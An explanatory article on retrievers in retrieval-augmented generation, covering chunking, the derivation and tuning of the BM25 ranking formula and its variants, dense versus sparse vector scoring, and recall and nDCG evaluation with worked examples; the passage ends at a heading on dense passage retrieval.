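# BM25 and dense embedding retrieval in retrieval-augmented systems

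## What a retriever does in a retrieval-augmented system

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A search component, the retriever, selects a few passages that look relevant to the question, and the language model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a Wikipedia search index to a text generator. Part of the appeal was that people could update the system's information by replacing the index, without retraining the generator.

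Two kinds of retriever are widely used, and many systems run both. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Dense retrieval turns the query and each document into embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers, and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a software company puts a chatbot in front of its support articles, and a customer types "Error code TS-999". (The query is an example in Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a guide for developers from the company behind the Claude models.)

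The company's software does most of its work before the customer arrives. It cuts each article into chunks, because a whole manual is too long to rank or hand over as one piece. Anthropic describes chunks of at most a few hundred tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) instead used the documents' own section headings to divide 415 intelligence reports into 55,353 chunks, with a mean length of about 285 tokens.

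Large chunks carry more context but also more irrelevant text, while small chunks are easier to find but may lack the context needed to understand them (*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, 2026). Chunking can also split an answer in two, so *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks whether the correct answer survives chunking at every chunk size before any search is run.

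A common remedy is to overlap the chunks. In the medical study, each 256-token chunk shares 64 tokens with its neighbor. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) varied chunking method, size and overlap on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. Overlap brought no measurable benefit and increased the resources needed for indexing. Plain sentence-based chunks did as well as chunks split by meaning, up to about 5,000 tokens of context. The study used one dataset and one small generator, so its results may not hold for other material, such as long technical manuals.

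The software then builds an index over the chunks. When the question arrives, the retriever uses the index to find the k chunks with the highest scores, where k might be 5 or 100. Some systems pass these chunks to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together and gives the pair a new score. Anthropic's reranker took 150 candidates and kept 20. The program pastes the remaining chunks into the prompt next to the question, and the language model answers.

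Research pipelines follow the same plan with more components. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a track for RAG. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that the organizers provided to participants. Two retrievers each fetched 1,000 chunks, a merging rule combined the two lists, a large reranker reordered the result, and the top 100 went to the generator.

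A small collection needs none of this. Below about 200,000 tokens, or some 500 pages, Anthropic's advice is to put everything in the prompt.

### Why the retriever matters

When the retriever misses a document, the language model can still answer from memory, but memory was a poor substitute in the original system. Lewis and colleagues' system answered about 44% of Natural Questions correctly overall, and 11.8% when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Current models have memorized far more, so the second figure would presumably be higher today for questions about public facts. It would probably not be higher for questions about a company's internal error codes, which no model saw in training.

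In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) show the effect more clearly because they changed only the search and kept the same generator, a compressed Llama-3-8B. They gave it the top two Wikipedia passages for each question and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average F1 was 0.328 with BM25, 0.402 with BM25 plus a reranker, and 0.480 with E5, a dense retriever. E5's score was 46% higher than that of BM25 alone. The three may well rank differently on other collections.

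### Shared words and shared meaning

BM25 easily handles the error code "TS-999" because very few articles contain that string, and one that does is almost certainly the right one. Anthropic warns that an embedding model might return material about error codes in general and miss the exact match. Such a model has mostly learned meaning in ordinary language, which does little to distinguish TS-999 from TS-998.

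Suppose another customer writes "the program forgets my settings every time I restart it", and the right article contains the sentence "Preferences do not persist across sessions". The two share no words, so BM25 gives the article's sentence a score of zero, however well it answers the question. A good embedding model places the two texts close together because people use them to describe the same situation.

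Researchers call this second difficulty vocabulary mismatch, which occurs when the searcher and the document's writer choose different words for the same thing. Such mismatch is normal. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied which words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first widely used response was latent semantic analysis, which derived short vectors from patterns of word use. The same problem motivates dense retrieval today.

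BM25 handles differences in wording better when the query is a full question to a chatbot than when it is a single command or label, because a question contains several words and BM25 can still find a passage that matches only some of them. But the fewer words match, the less information BM25 has for ranking the passage.

### Two kinds of vector, one operation

In *A Proposed Conceptual Framework for a Representational Approach to Information Retrieval*, Lin (2021) shows that BM25 and dense embedding retrieval have the same mathematical form. Each turns the query into a vector $q$ and the document into a vector $d$, then scores the pair by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of entries in the same position.

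$$s(q,d) = \sum_i q_i\, d_i$$

For BM25, the vector has one position for every word in the collection's vocabulary. The query vector holds a 1 for each word in the query and a 0 everywhere else. The document vector holds a weight from BM25's formula for each word in the document and a 0 everywhere else. In an invented example where the software keeps "TS-999" as a single word, the right article has weights of 1.1 for "error", 1.4 for "code" and 7.8 for "TS-999", so its score is 10.3. A general article on error codes, with weights of 1.6 for "error" and 1.9 for "code", scores 3.5. Only words that appear in both the query and the document add to the score, because every other product contains a zero.

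These vectors are called sparse because almost all of their entries are zero. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin, 2021) reports counts for MS MARCO, a standard collection of 8.8 million short web passages. The BM25 vocabulary had 2,660,824 words, each with its own position in the vector. An average passage had nonzero values in about 30 of those positions, and an average query in about 6.

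A dense vector is short, with nearly all of its entries nonzero, and no position corresponds to a particular word. Lin gives 768 numbers as typical; small models use 384, and some large ones use thousands. With three invented numbers instead of 768, the restart question might become (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the article on preferences (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). Their inner product is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. An article on invoices at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would get 0.26. The model that produces the numbers has to learn from examples which texts belong together, and search quality depends on how well it has learned this.

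Because both methods score documents with inner products, the software can compute every document vector in advance and use fast methods to find the largest inner products. Sparse retrieval usually uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Dense retrieval normally uses an approximate search through a graph of neighboring vectors, which can miss a few of the best matches.

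The most common type of reranker, the cross-encoder, runs the query and document through a neural network together, so it can't compute anything about the pair before the query arrives. Scoring millions of documents this way would take far too long, so the reranker scores only a short list from the first stage. Lin reports an experiment on MS MARCO, with lists of up to 50,000 candidates, in which results improved as the reranker received more candidates and then plateaued. A short list therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, and the reranker can never recover a document that the first stage left out.

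Lin also objects that the usual comparison between BM25 and dense retrieval mixes up two differences. Dense vectors have a different shape from BM25's, and they also come from training on many examples, while BM25 has no training beyond the tuning of two settings. Learned sparse retrievers such as SPLADE separate these differences by keeping one position per vocabulary entry but letting a neural network choose the weights. The network can give weight to related words that the document never uses.

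### Scoring a ranking: recall@k and nDCG@10

To compare retrievers, researchers need queries for which someone has already marked the relevant documents. Recall@k is the share of those documents that appear among the first k results:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant documents in the first } k}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

Recall ignores order within the first k. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes order into account, along with degrees of relevance. Assessors give each document a grade, say from 0 for useless to 3 for excellent. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, each result contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank $i$. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible ranking (the "ideal" DCG), so that a perfect list scores 1:

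$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

Suppose the support collection holds four relevant articles for the restart question, with grades 3, 2, 2 and 1. The retriever returns five articles and misses one of the two with grade 2.

| Rank | Grade | Discount, log₂(rank + 1) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
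| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.322 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.585 | 0.387 |

Three of the four relevant articles are in the top five, so recall@5 is 0.75. Two are in the top three, so recall@3 is 0.5. The DCG is 3.887. The ideal order of relevance grades is 3, 2, 2, 1, which gives a DCG of 3 + 1.262 + 1 + 0.431 = 5.693. Ranks 6 to 10 are empty and add nothing, so nDCG@10 is 3.887 / 5.693 = 0.683.

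A reranker that swapped the first and third articles would raise nDCG@10 to 0.771 without changing recall@5. A perfect reranker could reach only 0.837, because one relevant article is missing from the five retrieved. In the full TREC pipeline, reranking also raised nDCG@30, from 0.6009 to 0.6462, but left recall@100 at 0.2274. The identical recall suggests that the reranker reordered the same hundred chunks, although the overview describes it as working on the top 1,000. The low recall is less worrying than it looks, because TREC's queries are broad and several sentences long, so many chunks can be relevant to each one. If 400 chunks are relevant, a list of 100 cannot have a recall above 0.25.

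Some studies use another version of nDCG. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) replaces the grade with $2^{\text{grade}} - 1$, which gives excellent documents more influence. The five articles above would then score 0.636 instead of 0.683. The two versions agree when the only grades are 0 and 1, but otherwise comparing scores across papers requires checking which formula each paper uses.

The choice of test collection matters far more than that. On TREC's long queries, BM25 had an nDCG@30 of 0.347, against 0.499 for the dense retriever Arctic-Embed-L and about 0.596 for SPLADE. Solopova and colleagues tested 15 retrievers on their intelligence reports and found that BM25 did as well as the best dense model they tried, with an nDCG@10 of 0.787 against 0.785 for bge-m3. Their test somewhat favors BM25, since BM25 was part of the search system that picked the passages used to build the reference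 answers. They also found that the unit of measurement can hide differences between retrievers altogether. When any chunk from the right report counted as correct, every system had a recall@10 of at least 0.93.

### Retrieval quality and answer quality

Recall and nDCG measure the quality of the list that the retriever returns. Users care about the answer, which researchers measure separately with F1, exact match with a reference answer, or faithfulness (the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved text supports). TREC deliberately evaluates retrieval and answers separately. It scores only the ranked list in one task, and in another it gives every participant the same list so that differences in the answers come from the generators.

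The two kinds of score can diverge because the answer may be cut from the retrieved text before the model sees it. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from more than one document, and kept only the cases where the retriever had found every necessary paragraph. In 27% of them, the answer was missing from the text that reached the model because the program had trimmed the paragraphs to fit a 160-token budget. Answer F1 was 0.61 when the answer survived the trimming and 0.20 when it did not. The budget was less than an average chunk in Solopova and colleagues' collection, so the loss in an ordinary system should be a good deal smaller. Some of the 27% were also cases where the text contained a paraphrased answer that Bala's exact-match check could not detect.

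Larger context budgets can also lower answer quality. Bennani saw it drop once the context passed about 2,500 tokens. Anthropic recommends 20 chunks over 10 or 5, but the measure it reports is 1 minus recall@20, the share of relevant chunks that the search missed. This kind of measure can never get worse as the list grows, so it is weak evidence about answer quality.

A passage can also be relevant by an assessor's standards but useless to the model. Tian and colleagues give the example of a question asking who has won the most NBA MVP awards. One passage marked as relevant mentions a player who won the award "a record six times" but leaves out his name. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any passage, but got the answer wrong when given this one.

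Irrelevant passages can also reduce accuracy, and some do more harm than others, but nDCG scores them all zero. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages were either weak distractors, which rarely led a model to answer when given alone, or strong distractors, which usually did. Standard retrieval metrics rate the two conditions equally, but accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors. Even Llama 70B fell from 90.3% to 83.5%. Trappolini and colleagues also cite earlier work in which irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers did more harm than those from weaker ones, presumably because they looked more like real answers.

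## The Okapi system: how BM25 scores a document

Okapi was an experimental search system at City University in London, first built for casual users of bibliographic databases. In the early 1990s, Stephen Robertson, Stephen Walker and their colleagues turned it into a test bed for ranking formulas. BM25 is one of a numbered series of these formulas, and BM stands for "best match". The formula is based partly on probability theory and partly on what worked in experiments.

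### Ranking by probability of relevance

The theory starts from the probability ranking principle, which Robertson published in 1977. If a system ranks documents by their probability of relevance, using all the evidence it has, its results are the best that this evidence allows. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) gives two assumptions behind the principle, that a document is either relevant or not and that its relevance does not depend on the other documents. Both assumptions are debatable. The second fails in a RAG system whenever two chunks contain the same fact, because both rank near the top although one of them adds nothing to the prompt.

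A search engine can't observe the probability that a document is relevant, so it has to estimate it from words. The derivation first replaces this probability with odds. It then uses Bayes' rule to express the odds in terms of how much more often a document with the same words turns up among relevant documents than among the others. Finally, it drops a factor that is the same for every document and takes a logarithm, which turns products into sums. None of these steps changes the order of the documents, so the derivation is exact up to this point.

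Two assumptions make the result usable. One is that words occur independently of each other within the relevant documents, and again within the non-relevant ones. The other is that words outside the query provide no evidence either way. The log odds then become a sum over the query's words, where $tf_t$ is the term frequency, the number of times word $t$ occurs in the document:

$$\log\frac{P(d\mid \text{rel})}{P(d\mid \text{nonrel})} \approx \sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{P(tf_t\mid \text{rel})}{P(tf_t\mid \text{nonrel})}$$

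Words like "supreme" and "court" are plainly not independent. Robertson and Zaragoza reply that classifiers that assume independence work well in other fields even when the assumption is far from true. They also cite the information scientist William Cooper, who derived the same formula from the weaker assumption that words may depend on each other, as long as they do so to the same degree in relevant and non-relevant documents.

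### From relevance judgments to IDF

The simplest version of the model, the binary independence model, records only whether a document contains a word. Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones worked out the weight for this case in 1976. If a share $p$ of the relevant documents and a share $q$ of the non-relevant documents contain the word, its weight is

$$w = \log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

A word in 80% of relevant documents and 5% of the others has a weight of log 76, or 4.33 (all logarithms here are natural). A word that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

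Estimating $p$ and $q$ requires some documents that a person has judged. Suppose that $n$ of the collection's $N$ documents contain the word, and that the user has marked $R$ documents as relevant, of which $r$ contain it. The estimated weight is

$$w = \log\frac{(r+0.5)\,(N-R-n+r+0.5)}{(n-r+0.5)\,(R-r+0.5)}$$

The added halves prevent infinite weights when one of the counts is zero. A word that occurs in 50 of a collection's 10,000 documents has a weight of 6.68 if the user marks ten documents as relevant and eight of them contain the word. If only one of the ten contains it, the weight is 3.46.

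Most searches come with no judgments at all. Setting $R$ and $r$ to zero leaves

$$\text{IDF} = \log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

which gives the same word a weight of 5.28. Two more assumptions are hidden in this step. The formula estimates $q$ as if every document in the collection were non-relevant, which is nearly true of any large collection. It also sets $p$ to 0.5 for every query word, which is just a convenient guess.

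The result is almost the same as log(N/n), the inverse document frequency (IDF) that Spärck Jones proposed in 1972 on the intuition that common words discriminate poorly between documents. In *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, Robertson (2004) complains that many papers call IDF a mere heuristic and then offer a theory for it, often based on Shannon's information theory. His main objection is that these theories make every word in a document informative, whether or not it is in the query, so they can't justify a search that looks only at the query's words. The relevance model includes an explicit assumption that justifies ignoring the other words.

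### Repeated words and the two-Poisson model

If scoring uses only whether a word is present, an article that mentions batteries once in passing scores the same as an article about batteries. To use the number of occurrences, Robertson and Walker (1994) returned to a model from the 1970s in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*. For each word, the model divides documents into "elite" documents, which are about the concept behind the word, and the rest. The word's count in each group follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean $\lambda$ for elite documents and a smaller mean $\mu$ for the others. Whether a document is elite can't be observed directly, but the count provides evidence of it.

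Let $p'$ be the share of relevant documents that are elite, and $q'$ the share of non-relevant documents that are. The weight of a word that occurs $tf$ times is then

$$w = \log\frac{\left(p'\lambda^{tf}e^{-\lambda}+(1-p')\mu^{tf}e^{-\mu}\right)\left(q'e^{-\lambda}+(1-q')e^{-\mu}\right)}{\left(q'\lambda^{tf}e^{-\lambda}+(1-q')\mu^{tf}e^{-\mu}\right)\left(p'e^{-\lambda}+(1-p')e^{-\mu}\right)}$$

In an invented example, elite documents use the word twice on average and other documents use it 0.1 times, with $p'$ at 0.8 and $q'$ at 0.05. The weight is 1.95 for one occurrence, 3.60 for two and 3.85 for three, and it never exceeds 3.87. This leveling-off, called saturation, happens because a document with two occurrences is almost certainly about the subject, so a third adds little.

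The trouble is that the formula has four unknowns for every word, and a search engine has no direct evidence about any of them. Robertson and two other colleagues had tried to estimate the Poisson means from data in 1981, with little benefit. So Robertson and Walker kept only the general shape of the curve, which is zero for a missing word and then rises toward a ceiling. They replaced the whole expression with

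$$w = \frac{tf}{k_1+tf}\cdot\text{IDF}$$

The derivation stops at the exact curve, which the simple curve approximates fairly loosely. In the invented example, with $k_1 = 1$, both curves are at about half of their ceiling at the first occurrence, but at the second the simple curve has reached 67% and the exact one 93%. For some values of the unknowns the exact curve is S-shaped, which the simple one can never be. The model doesn't determine $k_1$ either, and Robertson and Walker found it by trying values.

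### Long documents

The Poisson model only makes sense if all documents are about the same length. Robertson and Walker considered two reasons one document might be longer than another. Under the "verbosity hypothesis", the author of the longer document uses more words to cover the same material, so a search engine should divide the document's term counts by its length. Under the "scope hypothesis", the author covers more material, as if pasting several short documents together, and dividing would be a mistake.

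The experiments tested four formulas on about 743,000 documents, including news and computer-industry articles, technical abstracts and government notices, which ranged from a line or two to several hundred thousand words. Each of the 50 search topics had a shorter version of about 30 words and a longer one of about 81. The measure was average precision. At the rank of each relevant document, it takes the fraction of results up to and including that rank that are relevant. It then averages these fractions over all relevant documents, counting zero for any the search missed.

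| Formula | What it uses | Shorter queries | Longer queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM0 | Number of query words present | 0.142 | 0.035 |
| BM1 | IDF | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| BM15 | IDF and saturating counts | 0.214 | 0.074 |
| BM11 | IDF, saturating counts and document length | 0.300 | 0.263 |

Most of the gain came from adjusting for document length. Term counts alone helped slightly on the shorter queries and hurt results on the longer ones, presumably because very long documents have high counts for many terms. Robertson and Walker point out that BM11 and BM15 are identical when all documents have the same length. A RAG system that splits its collection into equal chunks should therefore gain much less from the length adjustment.

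For the longer queries, multiplying each word's weight by the number of times it occurs in the query also helped, raising BM11's average precision from 0.263 to 0.360. Robertson and Walker concluded that even rambling queries could be useful if users could be persuaded to enter them, and half-jokingly proposed a voice-recognition system. Many people now type or speak queries like that to chatbots.

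BM11 fully assumes the verbosity hypothesis. Since real collections contain both kinds of long document, Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994), in *Okapi at TREC-3*, combined BM11 and BM15 into a single formula, BM25, with a new parameter $b$ that sets the proportions of the two. They reported "slightly improved results, at the cost of another parameter to be guessed".

### The formula and its two settings

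In its usual form, BM25 gives document $D$ the following score for query $Q$, where $dl$ is the document's length and $avdl$ is the average length in the collection:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_t}$$

Each word's contribution to this sum is its entry in the document vector that Lin describes. The factor $k_1+1$ is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It scales the scores so that one occurrence in a document of average length contributes exactly the word's IDF. The 1994 version also had a component for repeated query words, with its own saturation, and a correction to the total score for length. Later experiments showed that the length correction was unnecessary and that the component for repeated query words could be a plain multiplication.

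The setting $k_1$ controls saturation. At $k_1 = 0$, the fraction equals 1 however often the word occurs, and BM25 simply adds up IDFs. When $k_1$ is very large, ten occurrences count almost ten times as much as one. At $k_1 = 1.2$, in a document of average length, two occurrences count 1.375 times as much as one, ten count 1.96 times as much, and no number of occurrences can count more than 2.2 times as much. This ceiling limits how much an author can raise a page's score by stuffing it with keywords.

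The setting $b$ controls length normalization. At $b = 0$, document length does not affect the score, while at $b = 1$, a document four times as long as another must contain four times as many occurrences of a query term to get the same score for that term.

In Robertson and Walker's trials with BM11, average precision depended strongly on $k_1$. On the shorter queries, it was 0.199 at $k_1 = 0$, 0.263 at 0.2, 0.300 at 1, 0.303 at 2, 0.259 at 10 and 0.179 at 50. Values between 1 and 2 are about equally good, and a nearly linear count ($k_1 = 50$) is worse than ignoring counts ($k_1 = 0$).

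Robertson and Zaragoza consider $k_1$ values between 1.2 and 2 and $b$ values between 0.5 and 0.8 reasonable in many circumstances. Lucene, the open-source search library underneath Elasticsearch and Solr, defaults to $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, according to Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*. Other values work better on some collections. Trotman, Puurula and Burgess (2014), in *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*, searched for the best settings on a Wikipedia collection and arrived at $k_1 = 1.1$ and $b = 0.3$. Collections of very long documents can need far more extreme values.

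### A worked example

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents with a mean length of 100 words, $k_1$ is 1.2, and $b$ is 0.75. The query has two words. The rarer one occurs in 50 documents, so its IDF is log(9950.5 / 50.5) = 5.283. The more common one occurs in 1,000, so its IDF is log(9000.5 / 1000.5) = 2.197. Document A is 100 words long, and document B is 400.

| | Document A | Document B |
| --- | --- | --- |
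| $k_1(1-b+b\cdot dl/avdl)$ | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Occurrences of the rarer word | 2 | 6 |
| Its fraction | 4.4 / 3.2 = 1.375 | 13.2 / 9.9 = 1.333 |
| Its contribution | 7.26 | 7.04 |
| Occurrences of the commoner word | 1 | 0 |
| Its contribution | 2.20 | 0 |
| Score | 9.46 | 7.04 |

Six occurrences in 400 words add slightly less to the score than two in 100. Document A also contains the second query word, so it ranks first by a clear margin. With $b$ at 0, document B would score 9.69 and rank first. A overtakes B once $b$ exceeds about 0.05, so almost any length normalization puts A first in this case.

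Whether A should rank above B depends on why B is long. If B consists of four short articles in one file, and one of them is entirely about the rarer word, BM25 has penalized a very good answer. Splitting B into chunks would fix that.

A search engine can use BM25 scores to compare documents for one query, but it can't tell from a score of 9.46 that a document is probably relevant, or compare that score directly with a similarity between embeddings. Robertson and Zaragoza warn that the derivation drops quantities that don't affect the ranking but are needed to recover a probability.

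### Okapi at TREC in 1994

The formula had its first large public test at TREC. In the first TREC, in 1992, Okapi had ranked documents by IDF alone, and its developers called the results undistinguished. They later noticed that a software limit had made even those results look better than they should have, because it cut off the longest documents, which ranking by IDF alone tended to place too high.

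Thirty-three groups took part in the third TREC, where the main task was to run 50 new topics against the collection that Robertson and Walker had used. City University submitted two fully automatic sets of results. One used plain BM25, with $k_1$ at 2 and $b$ at 0.75, and had an average precision of 0.337. The other had 0.401, the highest of any automatic entry, and did better than plain BM25 on 35 of the 50 topics.

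Two additions, query expansion and passage retrieval, raised Okapi's average precision. For query expansion, Okapi ran a first search, treated the top 30 documents as if a user had marked them relevant, and used the 1976 weight to pick up to 40 words from them for a second search. For a practice topic about international terrorism, the added words included "bomb", "attack" and "Libya". Passage retrieval scored the best run of consecutive paragraphs in a document as well as the whole document. Expansion alone raised average precision to 0.388, and passage retrieval alone raised it to 0.345.

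Expansion helped the winning entry a good deal, but BM25 was already a strong base. Harman's *Overview of the Third Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-3)* lists the scores of several leading groups' systems before either addition: 0.337 for City, 0.318 for the University of Massachusetts (on a slightly different average), 0.284 for Cornell and 0.258 for ETH Zurich. Cornell's best run, which added some 500 words to each query, scored 0.342, barely more than plain BM25.

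Harman advises against reading much into the exact order. Results varied far more between topics than between systems, and the top 20 runs did not differ significantly in a statistical test. The University of Massachusetts also scored higher than City with hand-edited queries.

### The inverted index

A search engine uses an inverted index to compute BM25 only for documents that contain at least one query word. For each word, the index lists the documents that contain it and the number of occurrences in each. The index also stores the length of every document. In the worked example, the rarer word's list has 50 entries and the more common word's has 1,000. The software reads both lists, adds up the words' contributions to each document's score, and keeps the highest totals. It scores at most 1,050 of the 10,000 documents and doesn't need to open their text.

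BM25 needs to score only the documents that contain at least one query word, because a missing word contributes exactly zero. In the original sum of the derivation, a missing query word counts against a document, so every document in the collection would need a score. Robertson and Zaragoza subtract the score of a document with none of the query words from every document's score. This amount is the same for all documents, so the ranking doesn't change, and only the query words present in a document contribute to its score.

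Saturation also lets the software skip some documents, because it limits what the more common word can add to a score to at most 2.2 × 2.197 = 4.83. If the software needs ten results and has already found ten documents with scores above 4.83, it can skip every document that contains the more common word but not the other.

As a result, BM25 runs quickly on ordinary hardware. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) measured Lucene on a four-core desktop computer with three collections of news articles. On a single thread, Lucene took between 52 and 120 milliseconds per query on average. Adding a document also takes little computation, because the software only appends entries to the lists and updates a few counts, with no model to retrain.

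### What counts as a word

Before building the index, the software splits the text into words, a step called tokenization. BM25's strength with rare strings depends on this step. If the tokenizer keeps "TS-999" whole, it produces a very rare word with a high IDF. If it splits the string at the hyphen into "TS" and "999", a search for "TS-999" also raises the score of any article containing "999", including one about a price of $999. The software must tokenize queries and documents in the same way, or a string in a query will not match the same string in a document.

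Many systems then apply stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "restart", "restarts" and "restarting" become one entry. Stemming is BM25's only built-in help with vocabulary mismatch, but it can also merge words with different meanings. The widely used Porter stemmer, for example, reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers". Many systems also use a stop word list to drop very common words such as "the". Okapi used a modified Porter stemmer, a list of about 250 stop words and rules that merged British and American spellings.

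Stemming and stop-word removal can matter a lot. Trotman and colleagues tried five stemmers with a BM25 variant on the Wikipedia collection. Average precision was 0.348 without stemming, 0.355 with a simple stemmer that mainly removes plural endings, 0.339 with Porter's stemmer, and 0.242 with the aggressive Lovins stemmer. Removing 988 stop words lowered the unstemmed result to 0.300. They tested this on only one collection, with queries they had also used for tuning, but the results are a good reason to check a search engine's language settings before changing its ranking formula.

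### Negative weights, fields and very long documents

The derived IDF is negative for a word in more than half of the documents, because the fraction inside the logarithm is below 1. A word in 6,000 of 10,000 documents has an IDF of −0.41, so a document that contains it scores lower than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. This flaw affects full questions to a chatbot, which contain many such words unless a stop word list removes them.

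Robertson traces the problem to the guess that $p$ is 0.5 for every word. A word that is in most documents is surely in most relevant documents too. In 1997 he and Walker let $p$ rise with the word's frequency, which changes the weight to log((N + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). Apache Lucene instead adds 1 inside the logarithm:

$$\text{IDF}_{\text{Lucene}} = \log\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

The sum in the brackets equals (N + 1) / (n + 0.5), so Lucene's patch is practically the same as the 1997 correction. Both give the word in the example a weight of 0.51. Kamphuis and colleagues' version of Lucene's formula also omits the factor $k_1+1$. With this version, documents A and B in the worked example would score 4.35 and 3.21 instead of 9.46 and 7.04, and A would still rank above B.

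BM25F extends the formula to documents with several fields, such as a title, a summary and a body. Adding up separate BM25 scores for each field defeats saturation when a word appears in several fields. Suppose one article has a query word once in each of its three fields, and another has two different query words once each in its body. If all the fields are of average length and the words are equally rare, the first article scores 3 times the IDF and the second only 2 times, although the second matches more of the query.

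BM25F first adds up a word's occurrences across the fields, with a weight for each field, then applies saturation once to the total. With equal field weights, the first article then gets 1.57 times the IDF and the second still gets 2. In the simplest version, a weight of 5 for titles has the same effect as repeating the title five times in the text. For one 2003 web search task, Robertson and Zaragoza report that the best weights were 38.4 for titles, 35 for the text of incoming links and 1 for the body, with $k_1$ at 27.5.

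BM25+ addresses BM25's tendency to score very long documents too low. In the worked example's collection, a 10,000-word document that contains a query word once has a fraction of 2.2 / 91.3 = 0.024, so BM25 hardly distinguishes it from a document without the word. BM25+, which Yuanhua Lv and ChengXiang Zhai proposed in 2011, adds a constant $\delta$, usually 1, to the fraction of every query word the document contains. The long document's fraction becomes 1.024, compared with 2 for a document of average length that also contains the word once. Their related variant, BM25L, adds a constant to the length-adjusted count before saturation.

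### How much the variants matter

The papers that introduced these variants reported improvements over BM25. Trotman and colleagues compared nine ranking functions inside one search engine, six of them from the BM25 family. They tuned each function on 68 Wikipedia queries and then tested it on 52 new ones. Average precision on the new queries ranged from 0.334 to 0.356, with BM25 at 0.346 and BM25+ at 0.356. No function was consistently best across nine TREC test sets. The most successful, a variant that computes a separate $k_1$ for each word, came first on five.

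Other parts of the system made a larger difference. Automatic query expansion raised plain BM25 from 0.346 to 0.365 on the new Wikipedia queries, and expansion with light stemming raised it to 0.384.

Kamphuis and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They exported one index to a database and wrote each of eight scoring formulas as a database query, so that tokenization, stemming and everything else stayed identical. On the largest set of queries, average precision ranged only from 0.252 to 0.257, and they found no statistically significant differences on any of the three collections. They also tested Lucene's shortcut of rounding each document length to fit into a single byte, which had a negligible effect on quality and saved a negligible amount of time.

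Their result is less conclusive for BM25+ and BM25L, because news articles are rarely long enough to need these variants and all the formulas shared the same $k_1$ and $b$. On one collection BM25+ scored 0.193 against 0.209 for the original formula, which would be a noticeable loss if it were real. For ordinary collections, though, the choice of variant is unlikely to explain a large difference between two published BM25 scores. Differences in stop words, stemming and the values of $k_1$ and $b$ are likelier causes, and Kamphuis and colleagues say researchers often fail to report these settings.

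### Word order, context and synonyms

All of these variants treat a document as a bag of words, so "The update broke the printer driver" and "the printer driver broke the update" get identical scores. Ignoring word order hurts retrieval less than one would expect. Robertson and Zaragoza review several attempts to reward query words that stand close together, and the reported gains were small. They argue that a person could usually judge a document's relevance even with its words scrambled, and that users add a word when a query would be ambiguous without it. When order does matter, as in "White House", a search engine can index the phrase as a single word, but someone has to decide which phrases to index this way.

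BM25 also ignores context. It treats "python" the same way in an article about snakes as in one about programming, and it matches a sentence that denies something as well as one that asserts it. Other words in the query often help separate the two meanings of "python", since an article that contains both "python" and "install" is probably not about snakes.

Vocabulary mismatch is a bigger problem. Query expansion helps when the first search finds some good documents, since these tend to contain the missing synonyms. Robertson and Zaragoza note that expansion tends to fail on difficult queries. If the first search for "forgets my settings" finds only articles about changing the settings, the second search will add words from those articles and may never find the one containing "preferences do not persist".

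## Dense Passage Retrieval: how embedding search works

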